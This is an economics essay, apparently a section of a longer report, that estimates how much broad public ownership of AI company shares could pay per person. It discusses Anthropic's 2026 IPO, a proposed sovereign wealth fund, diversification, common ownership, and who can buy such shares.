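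Bond investors seem to react to AI, but it is unclear what they believe. In the simplest model Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release made investors either expect slower growth in consumption or think that an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, was less likely. But investors could also be optimistic about growth. The gains may go to people who own risky assets, while everyone else expects to consume less and wants safe savings. In *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, this kind of inequality pushes the safe interest rate almost to zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. Investors may also expect faster growth to improve government finances and make government bonds safer. Kung, Paron and a co-author calculate in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that an extra tenth of a percentage point of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value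 of US government debt.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a study prompted by an earlier version of the paper on model releases, bears on the first explanation. According to Andrews and Farboodi, it finds that yields fall around releases of closed models, which only their developer can run or rent out, but rise around releases of models that anyone can download. We would expect this if investors thought that closed models enrich a few owners and open ones spread the gains, though other explanations are possible.

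Companies' spending suggests more confidence than interest rates do. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $381 billion in 2025 and are forecast to invest $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter find that productivity in the AI sector would have to multiply by about 2.7 to justify this investment. They estimate from share valuations that investors see roughly a 4% chance of another jump of that size in each year after 2030.

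Share prices probably already reflect a substantial AI boom and some chance of a transformative one, with few investors counting on explosive growth soon. People who are confident that explosive growth will come within a decade have reason to think AI shares are cheap, if they also believe shareholders will get the profits. Most other people should assume they are paying roughly what the shares are worth.

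### What a stake is worth per person

Giving people shares avoids the problem of price, but a small fraction of even a very valuable company does not go far among eight billion people. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. With 13.22 billion shares outstanding, that made the company worth about $1.10 trillion, according to Bercea, in *Anthropic IPO*. Divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, the whole company comes to $134 each. A 1% stake comes to $1.34 each, and after a hundredfold rise in the share price it would come to $134. By then Anthropic would be worth $110 trillion, nearly as much as the world economy produces in a year. (Counting employees' options and other promised shares, Bercea puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion, but the extra shares already have claimants.)

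Each person gets much more if a grant covers many companies and fewer people. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public wealth fund that would take half the stock of the largest American AI companies. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. That is correct for a population of about 342 million, but the payment depends heavily on the payout rate. A fund gradually shrinks if it pays out more than its investments earn after inflation, so a cautious manager might choose 3%.

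| Stake, divided equally | Value per person | Paid per year at 3% | At 4% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Anthropic, everyone in the world | $1.34 | $0.04 | $0.05 | $0.07 |
| 1% of Anthropic after a hundredfold rise, everyone in the world | $134 | $4 | $5 | $7 |
| $7 trillion fund, everyone in the world | $854 | $26 | $34 | $43 |
| $7 trillion fund, Americans only | $20,500 | $614 | $819 | $1,023 |

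The fund would pay an American family of four between about $2,500 and $4,100 a year. That would help many households but replace only a small part of a lost salary. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders says that if AI companies lose value, the companies will bear the losses and the federal government will not. The government would not have paid for the shares, but the fund would own half of each company and bear half of any loss, so payments to citizens would fall too.

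### Why paper value is not income

The payments in the table assume that the money is available, but most of it currently is not. Anthropic had revenue of about $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $567 million. It has also committed to spending about $900 billion, mostly on computing. By October its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, according to Bercea. If it kept a tenth of that as profit and paid it all out, each person in the world would receive about $1 a year, even if together they owned the entire company.

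A growing company may be right to pay no dividends for years, but someone who has just lost her job needs money now and would have to sell shares, perhaps at a low price.

A few people can do this without affecting the price, but the price would fall if a whole population did it. The $1.10 trillion figure is the total number of shares multiplied by the price at which Anthropic sold about 7% of them. The rest would probably sell only at a much lower price, which is one reason companies that go public usually make insiders wait before selling. The Sanders fund would face a similar problem if the companies paid no dividends. To pay out 5%, it would have to sell $350 billion of shares in the first year, more than four times what investors paid for shares in Anthropic's IPO.

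The difficulty would be worse if AI destroyed wages everywhere, which is the situation broad ownership is meant for. Most new shareholders would want to sell at the same time, and the only people with money to buy would be those who already have a lot of capital. Dividends avoid this problem because they come out of company earnings. So in the long run, shareholders as a group can live on AI profits only to the extent that companies pay them out.

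### How much growth would make small stakes enough to live on?

To pay every American $1,000 a month, the Sanders fund would have to grow to about 15 times its starting value if it paid out 4% a year, about 20 times at 3%, or about 12 times at 5%. At 15 times its starting value, the fund would be worth roughly $100 trillion and the companies roughly $200 trillion. The companies would then be worth almost three times as much as all the stock American households held in mid-2026.

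Share prices also limit how likely investors can think a fifteenfold rise within ten years is. If they require a return of 10% a year, a dollar of shares has to be worth $2.59 on average in ten years, before any dividends. They therefore cannot put the chance of such a rise above about 17% (2.59 divided by 15), or they would already have bid the price up. If they require 20% a year because the risk is so great, the limit is about 41%.

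For the world as a whole, it is easier to start from output than from share prices. If the public owns a fraction *s* of the AI companies, those companies pay out a fraction *q* of everything the world produces, and output per person is *y*, then each person receives

*s* × *q* × *y*

per year. World output is currently around $120 trillion, or $14,600 per person. Suppose AI companies became so dominant that they paid out 30% of it (*q* = 0.3), and everyone in the world had an equal claim on a tenth of their shares (*s* = 0.1). Each person would receive about $440 a year. That is well below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, but output would only need to grow about two and a half times for the payment to reach it. A payment of $1,000 a month would need output to grow 27-fold, which takes about 110 years at 3% a year and under 13 years at 30%.

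The size of the stake matters as much as growth. If the public owned half of the companies instead of a tenth, output would need to grow only about fivefold to pay everyone $1,000 a month. With a 1% stake, output would need to grow more than 270-fold. The $1,000 might buy more if AI made most goods cheaper, but land and housing near good jobs or family could stay expensive, and people with larger stakes would also bid for them.

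## Why hold shares in several AI firms and not just one?

These calculations treat the AI companies as a single group, but a shareholder has to own the ones that succeed. Nobody knows which those will be, so Bostrom suggests buying shares in all the plausible contenders.

### Five companies and one winner

Suppose five companies are equally likely to capture the market for advanced AI. The winner will be worth $10 trillion and the other four nothing. If investors agree on these odds and we ignore interest, each company is worth $2 trillion today, so $2,000 buys a billionth of one of them. That stake will be worth $10,000 if the company wins, but there is an 80% chance that it will be worth nothing. Someone who instead spends $400 on each company will end up with $2,000 whichever one wins, because the $400 stake in the winner grows fivefold.

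Both investors get back $2,000 on average, so spreading the money only removes the risk of picking a loser. If the winner is worth $100 trillion, ten times what the market expected, the investor who spread the money has $20,000, while four in five people who backed a single company have nothing.

How people's shares are spread across companies also determines how equally the gains are distributed. Suppose one of five companies captures all the gains. If each person received shares in one randomly chosen company, a fifth of the people would get everything, and the Gini coefficient of the gains would be 0.8 by the formula used earlier for a national project. If everyone instead received a fifth as many shares in each company, it would be zero. A government that wants to spread the gains should therefore give people a mixed fund, not shares in particular companies.

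When some companies are more likely to win than others, the simplest approach is to own the same fraction of each. A fund that owns 0.1% of every contender will own 0.1% of the winner. Such a fund puts more money into companies with higher market values, which is roughly how most index funds work (funds that hold a whole market without trying to pick winners).

### What a fund of AI companies can miss

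The example only works if the winner is one of the five. If there is a 30% chance that some other company wins, someone who owns all five still has a 30% chance of losing everything.

Newcomers are a real risk because AI models lose customers quickly. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models very easily. A typical version of a leading model lost 96% of its share of revenue in its first year, and newer models from other companies took about four fifths of that lost share. Companies keep their positions for longer than individual versions do, because they carry what they have learned into the next version. But Zhang and colleagues estimate that this carried-over capability loses 39% to 50% of its value each year.

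A fund can add a new company once it lists its shares, but by then early investors may already have received much of the gain. Amazon invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and that stake was worth about $161 billion at the IPO price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). OpenAI is still unlisted. A fund that holds only American shares also gets no share of the gains if a Chinese company wins.

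Even a fund that owns shares in every AI developer could miss gains that go to their suppliers. Based on figures from the research company Sacra, Anthropic spent the equivalent of 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including the cost of both developing new models and running existing ones. Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Cloud companies also take a fee when customers buy Anthropic's models through their marketplaces. These sales accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

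Investors can add chip makers and cloud companies to the fund in case the gains from AI go to them rather than to AI developers. A fund that holds the whole stock market also includes many of the businesses that use AI. However, nobody can buy shares in the gains that go to consumers, and each extra company leaves less money to invest in the eventual winner.

### How competition changes what there is to share

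If all five companies survive and compete on price, their shareholders may earn little, even those who own shares in all five. In the earlier example of the claims handler, a monopolist could keep nearly all of the $50,000 saving, but several companies with equally good services would have to lower their prices and pass the saving on to insurers or their customers.

Let *S* be the total gain from AI and *f* the fraction of it that AI companies keep as profit. A household that receives a fraction *k* of the profits and a fraction *u* of the gains to users then gets

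[*kf* + *u*(1 − *f*)] × *S*

Suppose a household owns a tenth as many shares as the average household and gains 60% as much from lower prices. If the companies keep 90% of the gain, the household receives 15% of what it would get from an equal division of *S*. If they keep 2.2%, it receives 59% with the same shares.

The 2.2% is the economist William Nordhaus's estimate of how much of the value of past innovation went to the innovators. Nearly all the rest went to users, mostly through lower prices. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the estimate covers American business outside farming for the whole postwar period. Nordhaus estimates that innovators capture about 7% of the gains at first and that their advantage then wears away.

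Nordhaus also considered what could have justified the rise in technology shares between 1995 and 2000. In his example, the companies had to keep 90% of the gains from a large increase in productivity growth for their value to rise by $6 trillion, close to the actual increase. Share prices then collapsed, even though the internet went on to change the economy. Investors in AI could likewise be right about the technology but misjudge who will profit from it.

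His estimate is an average over many industries, most with several competitors, so it is weak evidence about a company that takes the whole market. It also comes from a period when most people had wages to spend. If AI eliminates wages, *u* falls for everyone who lived on them.

### How much AI companies keep now

So far, competition has made AI much cheaper. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis find that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it has recently fallen by about 71% a year. Companies rarely cut the prices of existing models, but new models offer more for the same money.

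The market for running language models has also become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The market's score fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly equivalent to going from two equal companies to five. That is still above 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 American merger guidelines.

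Much of the pressure comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They cost about 90% less than comparable closed models, according to Demirer and colleagues, but fewer customers have switched than this price gap suggests. An earlier version of their paper, quoted by whoisnnamdi in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, found that open models consistently handled less than 30% of the text that customers processed. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, concludes that closed models keep their pricing power for the most important work.

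Anthropic's accounts show some pressure on prices and more on costs. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. That is small next to revenue of $17 billion. Its operating margin, excluding share-based pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of expensive short-term computing contracts.

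AI companies can therefore still charge well for their newest models, but they have to keep paying to develop better ones. The evidence probably overstates competition somewhat, because OpenRouter's customers switch easily and its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts. But for now, the market looks more like the history Nordhaus describes than a monopoly. That makes shares in all the contenders a kind of insurance against competition failing. They may pay little while competition keeps AI cheap, and should pay a great deal if one company no longer faces it.

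### The stakes that AI companies and funds already hold

Many investors already own stakes in several competing AI firms. At Anthropic's IPO, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, though both sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Google bought part of its stake in a $26 billion share sale alongside Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Microsoft has also invested roughly $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future*.

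Venture capital funds used to avoid backing direct competitors, but at least 95 investors now own parts of both Anthropic and OpenAI (Shopifreaks, *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors*, 2026, citing the New York Times). Together, the two companies have raised over $310 billion, and few large funds could risk missing out on either.

Ordinary savers also own a very small part of Anthropic through Amazon. Liverance (2026), in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion*, calculates that the stake makes up about 5.5% of Amazon's market value, so $1,000 of Amazon shares contains $55 of Anthropic. If Amazon is 4% of an index fund, $1,000 in the fund contains $2.20 of Anthropic. After a hundredfold rise in Anthropic's value, the $2.20 would become $220, whereas $1,000 invested directly in Anthropic would become $100,000.

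Bostrom points out that people in countries on poor terms with the US can get this sort of diluted exposure too. In the most extreme scenarios, he argues, even a tiny fraction of the gains would satisfy almost any personal need. But he doubts that such exposure would reassure people in advance as much as a visible stake in AI companies would.

These cross-holdings also make diversification less effective than it looks. Between January and September 2026, Amazon's stakes in private companies gained $62.9 billion in value, according to Lichtenberg. Most of that gain came from Anthropic. If Anthropic's value fell, Amazon would lose some of the gain and could also lose a large customer. Sharma (2026) worries in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that such links could turn a fall in AI shares into a wider crisis. A fund of AI companies protects its owners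 from picking the wrong company, but not from losses if the whole industry does badly.

### Do shareholders who own every rival weaken competition?

Investors who own shares in all the rival AI companies have less reason to want them to compete. Suppose one company could gain $1 billion in profit by cutting its prices, while its rival would lose $1.5 billion. Shareholders who own only the first company would want the price cut, but those who own equal fractions of both would lose money because combined profits would fall by $500 million.

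Economists describe this by assuming that a company's managers maximise

*π*₁ + *κπ*₂

where *π*₁ is their own company's profit, *π*₂ the rival's, and *κ* the weight they give to the rival because their shareholders also own it. At *κ* = 0 the two compete normally, and at *κ* = 1 they act like a single company. The price cut in the example goes ahead only if *κ* is below two thirds.

The best-known evidence that shared ownership of competing firms can raise prices comes from American airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported in 2018 that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners. One of their tests used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival asset manager, which increased the overlap in airlines' ownership on some routes more than on others.

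Other economists dispute the result. The airline study's measure of common ownership also depends on the airlines' market shares, which can change together with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone attributed the correlation to those market shares and found no effect from ownership. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson found that breakfast cereal prices were more consistent with companies maximising their own profits than with companies serving common owners.

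Critics also doubt that an index fund would bother to influence airfares. Schmalz and others reply that it doesn't have to, because managers may compete less hard if their largest shareholders never push them to.

The argument is harder to apply to shareholders who cannot vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Amazon and Google hold non-voting Anthropic shares, while a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. The venture funds' stakes are mostly small. In *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides*, an analyst argues that conflicts of interest matter less when each investor owns so little of the company.

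But Google doesn't need votes at Anthropic to compete less hard with it. If Google's Gemini models take a dollar of profit from Anthropic, Google's stake loses about 13 cents, so *κ* is roughly 0.13, which is a weak reason to hold back. Google's and Amazon's role as suppliers seems more worrying. Anthropic's prospectus warns that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, and may put their own computing needs first.

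### How antitrust law treats these holdings

American antitrust law can apply to partial stakes. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids share purchases that may substantially lessen competition, but exempts those made solely for investment. Section 8 generally bars the same person from sitting on the boards of two competitors. In 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street under Section 7 over their holdings in coal companies, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed.

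Merger authorities have mostly left stakes in AI companies alone because they look for one company gaining control of another. The UK regulator warned in 2024 of an "interconnected web" of AI investments and partnerships (Fortune, 2024). According to Tech Policy Press, the regulator then decided that neither Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI nor Amazon's with Anthropic qualified as a merger it could review.

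Stricter rules on institutional investors could limit diversification. Eric Posner, Fiona Scott Morton and Glen Weyl have proposed that large institutional investors in a concentrated industry should either own shares in only one of its companies or keep their total stake to 1% of the industry, with an exception for purely passive index funds. In AI, this rule could force a pension fund that wants more than 1% of the industry to choose a single company. Individuals could still spread their money over several funds, but a public wealth fund with large stakes in every AI company would need an exemption.

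### One company or several

Whether less rivalry would be harmful depends on how dangerous AI is. On ordinary economic grounds it would be, and Bostrom makes this case for OGI-N, which has several companies. When a company improves its model, it takes some profit from rivals, but customers also get benefits they don't pay for. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the lost profit is only about three quarters as large as those benefits, so companies invest too little in better models. Their calculation leaves out accidents and misuse.

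Those dangers are the basis of Bostrom's case for OGI-1, with its single leading company. A company without close rivals has more time to test its safeguards, and it can refuse to develop a harmful product without another company developing it instead. Forethought also favours a monopoly, though under an international project with protections against the leading country becoming a dictatorship. Anthropic's plans suggest that rivalry does limit caution. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

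In principle, shareholders who own stakes in every leading AI company could help restrain the race between them. They would lose little if one company paused and another overtook it, and they would share in the losses from a disaster. But they have few votes at Anthropic, and owning competing companies would give them reason to welcome higher prices as well as tolerate a pause. A regulator that required the same safety tests of every company could slow them all down while leaving them free to compete on price. That seems better than hoping common owners will restrain the race without also weakening price competition.

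Diversification would still be useful under OGI-1, since investors don't know which company the government will choose. If that company buys its rivals with its own shares, people who own the rivals become part-owners of the monopoly. But the government could refuse to license the rivals, which might make their shares almost worthless. An investor who had split her money equally between five companies would then lose most of the value of four stakes, but keep her stake in the monopoly.

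## Who can buy shares in the leading AI firms?

An investor can spread her money across all the leading AI firms only if each of them will sell her shares. Anthropic did not sell shares to the general public until November 2026, and OpenAI still doesn't.

### How private companies choose their owners

A company that wants to offer shares to the American public must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish a prospectus with audited accounts and a description of the risks. Private companies avoid this by selling under exemptions. Some exemptions let anyone buy, but they cap how much a company can raise. The highest cap, under Regulation A, is $75 million a year, far less than the $30 billion Anthropic raised in a single round in February 2026.

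The exemptions that suit such a round mostly limit buyers to "accredited investors". An individual qualifies with an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years ($300,000 with a spouse or partner) or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. People with certain professional licences also qualify. SEC staff estimated in 2023 that 18.5% of American households qualified, up from about 2% in 1983, largely because the thresholds had not risen with inflation.

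Accredited investors can buy new shares only from a company that wants their money, and companies raising billions prefer large funds. They can instead buy from an employee or an early investor, but most start-ups require their board to approve such sales of common stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Requiring approval keeps competitors from becoming shareholders and helps the company stay private, because a company with 2,000 shareholders on its register, or 500 who are not accredited, must generally publish accounts as a listed company does.

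Many people tried to get around these limits through special purpose vehicles (SPVs), companies that exist to hold one investment. Some SPVs buy shares, while others only sign a contract with a shareholder, who promises to pass on the gains. Crypto companies also sell tokens that are supposed to track the value of a private company's shares.

Anthropic rejected all of these in a notice first published in February 2026. It warned that any transfer its board had not approved was void, that SPVs could not hold its stock, and that tokens and similar products might be worthless. It advised readers to assume that any offer to the public, even an indirect one, "is invalid" (Anthropic 2026). By May the notice listed eight trading platforms. Two of them, Hiive and Forge, told Axios that they only handle sales the company has approved. OpenAI had taken the same position in 2025. After the broker Robinhood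 gave European customers "OpenAI tokens", OpenAI said that the tokens were not equity and that it had not approved them.

The companies have a fair point, since people who buy such products can lose everything even if Anthropic succeeds. But the notice leaves buyers' legal position unclear. Axios thought Anthropic was unlikely to do much enforcement, because the legal trouble could delay its IPO. Private contracts between a shareholder and an SPV are also almost impossible to police, and Delaware law requires shareholders' consent to restrictions that a company introduces after they buy their shares. Some buyers will probably get their money, but they depend on an intermediary keeping its promise and have no rights against Anthropic.

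### How much growth the public missed

Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 (Anthropic 2025), $380 billion the following February (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value*, 2026) and $965 billion in May (Quartz 2026). At the IPO price in November, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, including promised shares, or about eight times its value just over 14 months earlier. Part of the increase was cash from new investors, who received newly issued shares in return, so the shares of an investor from September 2025 were worth about six times what she had paid.

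Anthropic would have to be worth about $12 trillion for a buyer at the IPO to see its value multiply by eight again. But this comparison uses a company that succeeded. Investors in September 2025 did not know it would, and many who backed other start-ups lost their money.

Some ordinary savers took part indirectly. Investors in the September 2025 round included GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. According to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*, several investment trusts in Britain held Anthropic shares before the IPO. Anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in these trusts. Access IPOs' *Anthropic Stock*, a marketing page, described an American venture fund with exposure to Anthropic that accepted investments as small as $10. These funds spread their money over many companies, so only a small part of each investment went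 to Anthropic.

American politicians want to open private markets to more people. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Labor Department to reconsider its guidance on private assets in 401(k) retirement plans, and told the SEC to consider making access easier, including by revising the definition of an accredited investor. The House of Representatives passed a bill that year to let people qualify by taking an exam, which would measure their understanding of the risks better than their income does. The change to retirement plans could reach many more people, though they would mostly get a small slice of a managed fund and pay higher fees than for an index fund. Neither change would require an AI company to sell shares to these investors.

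### Anthropic's IPO

In an IPO, investment banks called underwriters collect orders, agree a price with the company and decide who gets how many shares. They usually favour large funds, and a few retail brokers get a portion for their customers.

On 17 November 2026, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The next day, the company and its seven co-founders sold 980 million shares at $83. The buyers received ordinary voting shares, but the founders kept a narrow majority in most votes.

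Anthropic considered reserving up to 20% of its IPO for retail investors (individuals investing their own money). It may have had a commercial reason, since an analyst at the data company PitchBook called retail money "less sensitive to price" (Dina 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*). The retail portion in the final prospectus was less than 20%, according to Bercea, and a brief report by the Chinese outlet Yicai put it at about 15% (第一财经, *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者*, 2026). The prospectus described no directed share programme, which would have let Anthropic reserve shares for people it chose, such as customers or employees' families.

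Individuals in several countries besides the United States could apply for shares in Anthropic's IPO. Australians had a separate prospectus and one week to apply (Information Age 2026, *Australians get chance to buy into Anthropic IPO*). Anthropic also planned retail sales in Canada, Japan, Britain, Switzerland and nine countries of the European Economic Area (杨 2026, *Anthropic公布向全球散户配售的网络*). Together with the US, these countries have about 865 million people, a little over a tenth of the world's population. The offer did not extend to China, India, Brazil or any country in Africa.

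Investors who were allowed to apply for shares did not always get them. CFi.CN's *Anthropic“超级IPO”* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, reports that more than half of the about 1,200 institutions that placed orders received nothing, and that European investors were almost shut out. A senior Robinhood executive said that every Robinhood customer who wanted Anthropic shares got at least one, though demand far exceeded supply. Crypto platforms that had promised tokens linked to IPO shares also ran short. *Crypto platform’s plan to offer tokenized shares for Anthropic IPO* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that one of them, Binance Wallet, offered refunds and free tokens.

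### Who received the first-day gain

Trading began on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price of $83. The price dropped to around $97 within about half an hour and closed at $97.17 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026). At the close, investors who had bought at the IPO price were up $14.17 a share, while those who had bought at the first trade were down 13%.

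The underwriters used an option to buy 147 million more shares, which brought the IPO to 1.127 billion shares. Anthropic also sold 313 million non-voting shares at $83 each in its private sale to Google and six other companies (Anthropic, 2026). If individuals received 15% of the IPO, the first-day gain was divided roughly as follows.

| Buyers at $83 | Shares | Gain at the first close | Share of the gain |
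|---|---|---|---|
| Retail investors | 169 million | $2.4 billion | 12% |
| Institutions and other IPO investors | 958 million | $13.6 billion | 67% |
| Seven companies in the private sale | 313 million | $4.4 billion | 22% |

Even if individuals received 20% of the IPO, they would get only 16% of the gain. A Robinhood customer with one share made $14.

The total matches that of Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, who estimated that Anthropic gave up $20.4 billion by selling shares at $83 (Tully 2026, *Anthropic just set an IPO record nobody’s bragging about*). Anthropic's existing owners bore most of this cost, because the company received less cash for the shares it issued. But the same rise in price added $169 billion to the value of the roughly 11.9 billion shares they still held. A higher IPO price would have left more money in the company and less for the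 new shareholders. A low price helps spread a company's gains only to the extent that the cheap shares go to people who own little.

Buying on the first day did not spread ownership much either. Vanda Research, which tracks retail trading, expected individuals to buy only $50 million to $60 million more of the stock than they sold, although they traded $700 million to $800 million of it in total. They paid for some of these purchases by selling other AI shares, so many of the buyers already owned shares in the industry, and some soon sold the new stock.

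### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also became an AI developer when it merged with his company xAI in February 2026. The merger raised its value from $800 billion to $1.25 trillion (The Philadelphia Inquirer 2026), and it went public in June at $1.75 trillion (Tangermann 2026). As with Anthropic, much of the growth came before the public could buy shares, though some of SpaceX's increase came from adding xAI, which previously had its own owners.

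The two IPOs had similar results. SpaceX raised $75 billion, compared with $81.3 billion for Anthropic before the underwriters' extra shares, and SpaceX's price rose 19.2% on the first day. Retail investors also bought a net $118 million of SpaceX shares on the market, and around a third of the investors who placed orders in its IPO received none. This suggests that small investors' difficulty in getting Anthropic shares was not unique to Anthropic. When banks price an IPO well below what the market will pay, investors want more shares than are on offer.

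OpenAI was worth $852 billion after a funding round in March 2026. It cleared a major obstacle to an IPO in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but had not gone public as of early December. In November, the media reported it planned to bring more wealthy individuals and family offices (firms that manage rich families' money) into a new private round. So for now, most people can own a stake in OpenAI only through its publicly traded investors, such as Microsoft, or through the few funds that hold it.

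### Why many people still cannot buy

Since 19 November, anyone with an account at a suitable broker has been able to buy Anthropic shares at the market price. Many brokers sell fractions of a share, so $10 is enough. Most of the people who still can't buy shares have no money to spare. According to the World Bank's *Global Findex 2025*, about 1.3 billion adults had no account with a bank or mobile money provider, let alone a broker.

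Other people have savings but face legal limits. American brokers may not deal with people under US sanctions, and generally cannot serve residents of Iran, Cuba or North Korea. Chinese citizens can exchange up to $50,000 a year for foreign currency, but they may not use it to buy foreign shares directly. They have to use approved funds, which have limited quotas. India lets residents send up to $250,000 a year abroad, including to buy shares, so most Indians are limited by their savings rather than by the law.

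US screening of foreign investors affects governments much more than individuals. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review purchases that give a foreigner control of an American company. If the company has critical technology or sensitive data, CFIUS can also review smaller stakes that come with a board seat, a role in important decisions or access to secret technical information. Somebody who buys a few shares on Nasdaq gets none of these. State funds can invest on a large scale, as GIC did when it co-led Anthropic's funding round in February 2026. But a Chinese state fund that tried to buy 20% of Anthropic, the upper limit Bostrom suggests for any one country, would almost certainly face a review.

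Diversifying across countries is harder still. Two Chinese AI developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, where foreigners can buy their shares. Other developers, including DeepSeek, are private. Chinese rules limit a single foreign investor to 10% of the shares in a company listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen, and all foreign investors together to 30%. China also restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so companies such as Alibaba sell foreigners shares in an offshore company that has contracts with the Chinese business but does not own all of it. If a Chinese court refused to enforce the contracts, these shareholders could lose much of their claim.

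Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have also prohibited Americans from making some private investments in Chinese AI developers and required them to report others. The rules generally exempt listed shares, so an American saver can buy Zhipu shares in Hong Kong, but an American venture fund may not be able to invest in a private competitor.

### Index funds and pensions

People can also own shares in AI companies without choosing to. An index fund buys whatever enters its index, so a worker whose retirement plan holds one gets a small stake in each large company that joins the index. Index providers changed their rules for very large IPOs in 2026, and SpaceX was the first test (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Nasdaq had proposed admitting the largest newcomers to its Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days. The S&P 500 has traditionally required a year of trading and positive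 earnings, and Anthropic had a net loss of $80.75 billion in the first half of 2026.

An index fund's direct stake in Anthropic is very small at first, because most indexes count only the shares that are available to trade. The shares in Anthropic's IPO were worth about $110 billion at the first close. In an index whose tradable shares are worth $70 trillion, that comes to about $1.60 for every $1,000 invested. The fund's indirect stake through Amazon may be larger. Anthropic's weight will increase as insiders become free to sell, and it could reach about $18 per $1,000 if all its shares became tradable.

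Pension funds hold shares for people who would never open a brokerage account, but their members do not always receive the gains. In a 401(k), the worker's balance rises and falls with the investments. The Ontario Teachers' plan pays a pension based mainly on salary and years of work. If its Anthropic stake rises sharply in value, the plan becomes more secure and contributions may fall, but a retired teacher doesn't get a proportional increase. Counting everyone who belongs to a plan like this as an owner of AI would exaggerate how widely the gains are spread.

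### Should small investors be kept out?

The first argument for restricting access is that private companies can choose what to reveal, and small investors cannot negotiate for the accounts or legal protections that a large fund gets. Small investors may also be unable to sell their shares for years. When Anthropic published its prospectus, everyone could see its losses and computing commitments, and investors could judge the price for themselves.

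Small investors are also likely to be offered the worst deals. The economist Kevin Rock described this problem in IPOs in 1986. Suppose half of all IPOs rise by 17% and half fall by 10%, and an uninformed investor orders $1,000 of shares in each. Professionals order heavily in the good ones, so she gets only $200 of shares and gains $34. They avoid the bad ones, so she gets her full $1,000 and loses $100. She loses money on average even though the average IPO rises by 3.5%. Private markets could produce a similar pattern if the best companies can raise all they need from large funds and only the weaker ones turn to the public.

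Even a good company can be a poor investment if its shares are priced too high. Ritter's long-run data show that people who bought American IPOs at the end of the first day did worse, on average, than the market over the next three years. Anthropic's new shareholders also face a large increase in the supply of shares. According to Bercea, insiders will be free to sell roughly six billion more shares by mid-May 2027, over five times as many as were sold in the IPO. Investors know when these shares can be sold, so the price may already reflect the expected sales, but it could still fall if more insiders sell than expected.

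AI shares can lose value quickly, as they did in the autumn of 2026. US indexes were at seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. A household that had put $20,000 of emergency savings into those shares would have lost $5,000, perhaps just before it needed the money.

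These are good reasons to require disclosure and discourage people from investing money they will need soon. They are weaker reasons for a wealth test, which admits a rich person who knows nothing about AI and excludes an AI researcher with student debt. Excluding people also harms them if shares would insure them against losing their wages. American crowdfunding rules are a compromise: they let people below the wealth threshold invest but limit the amount according to their income and wealth.

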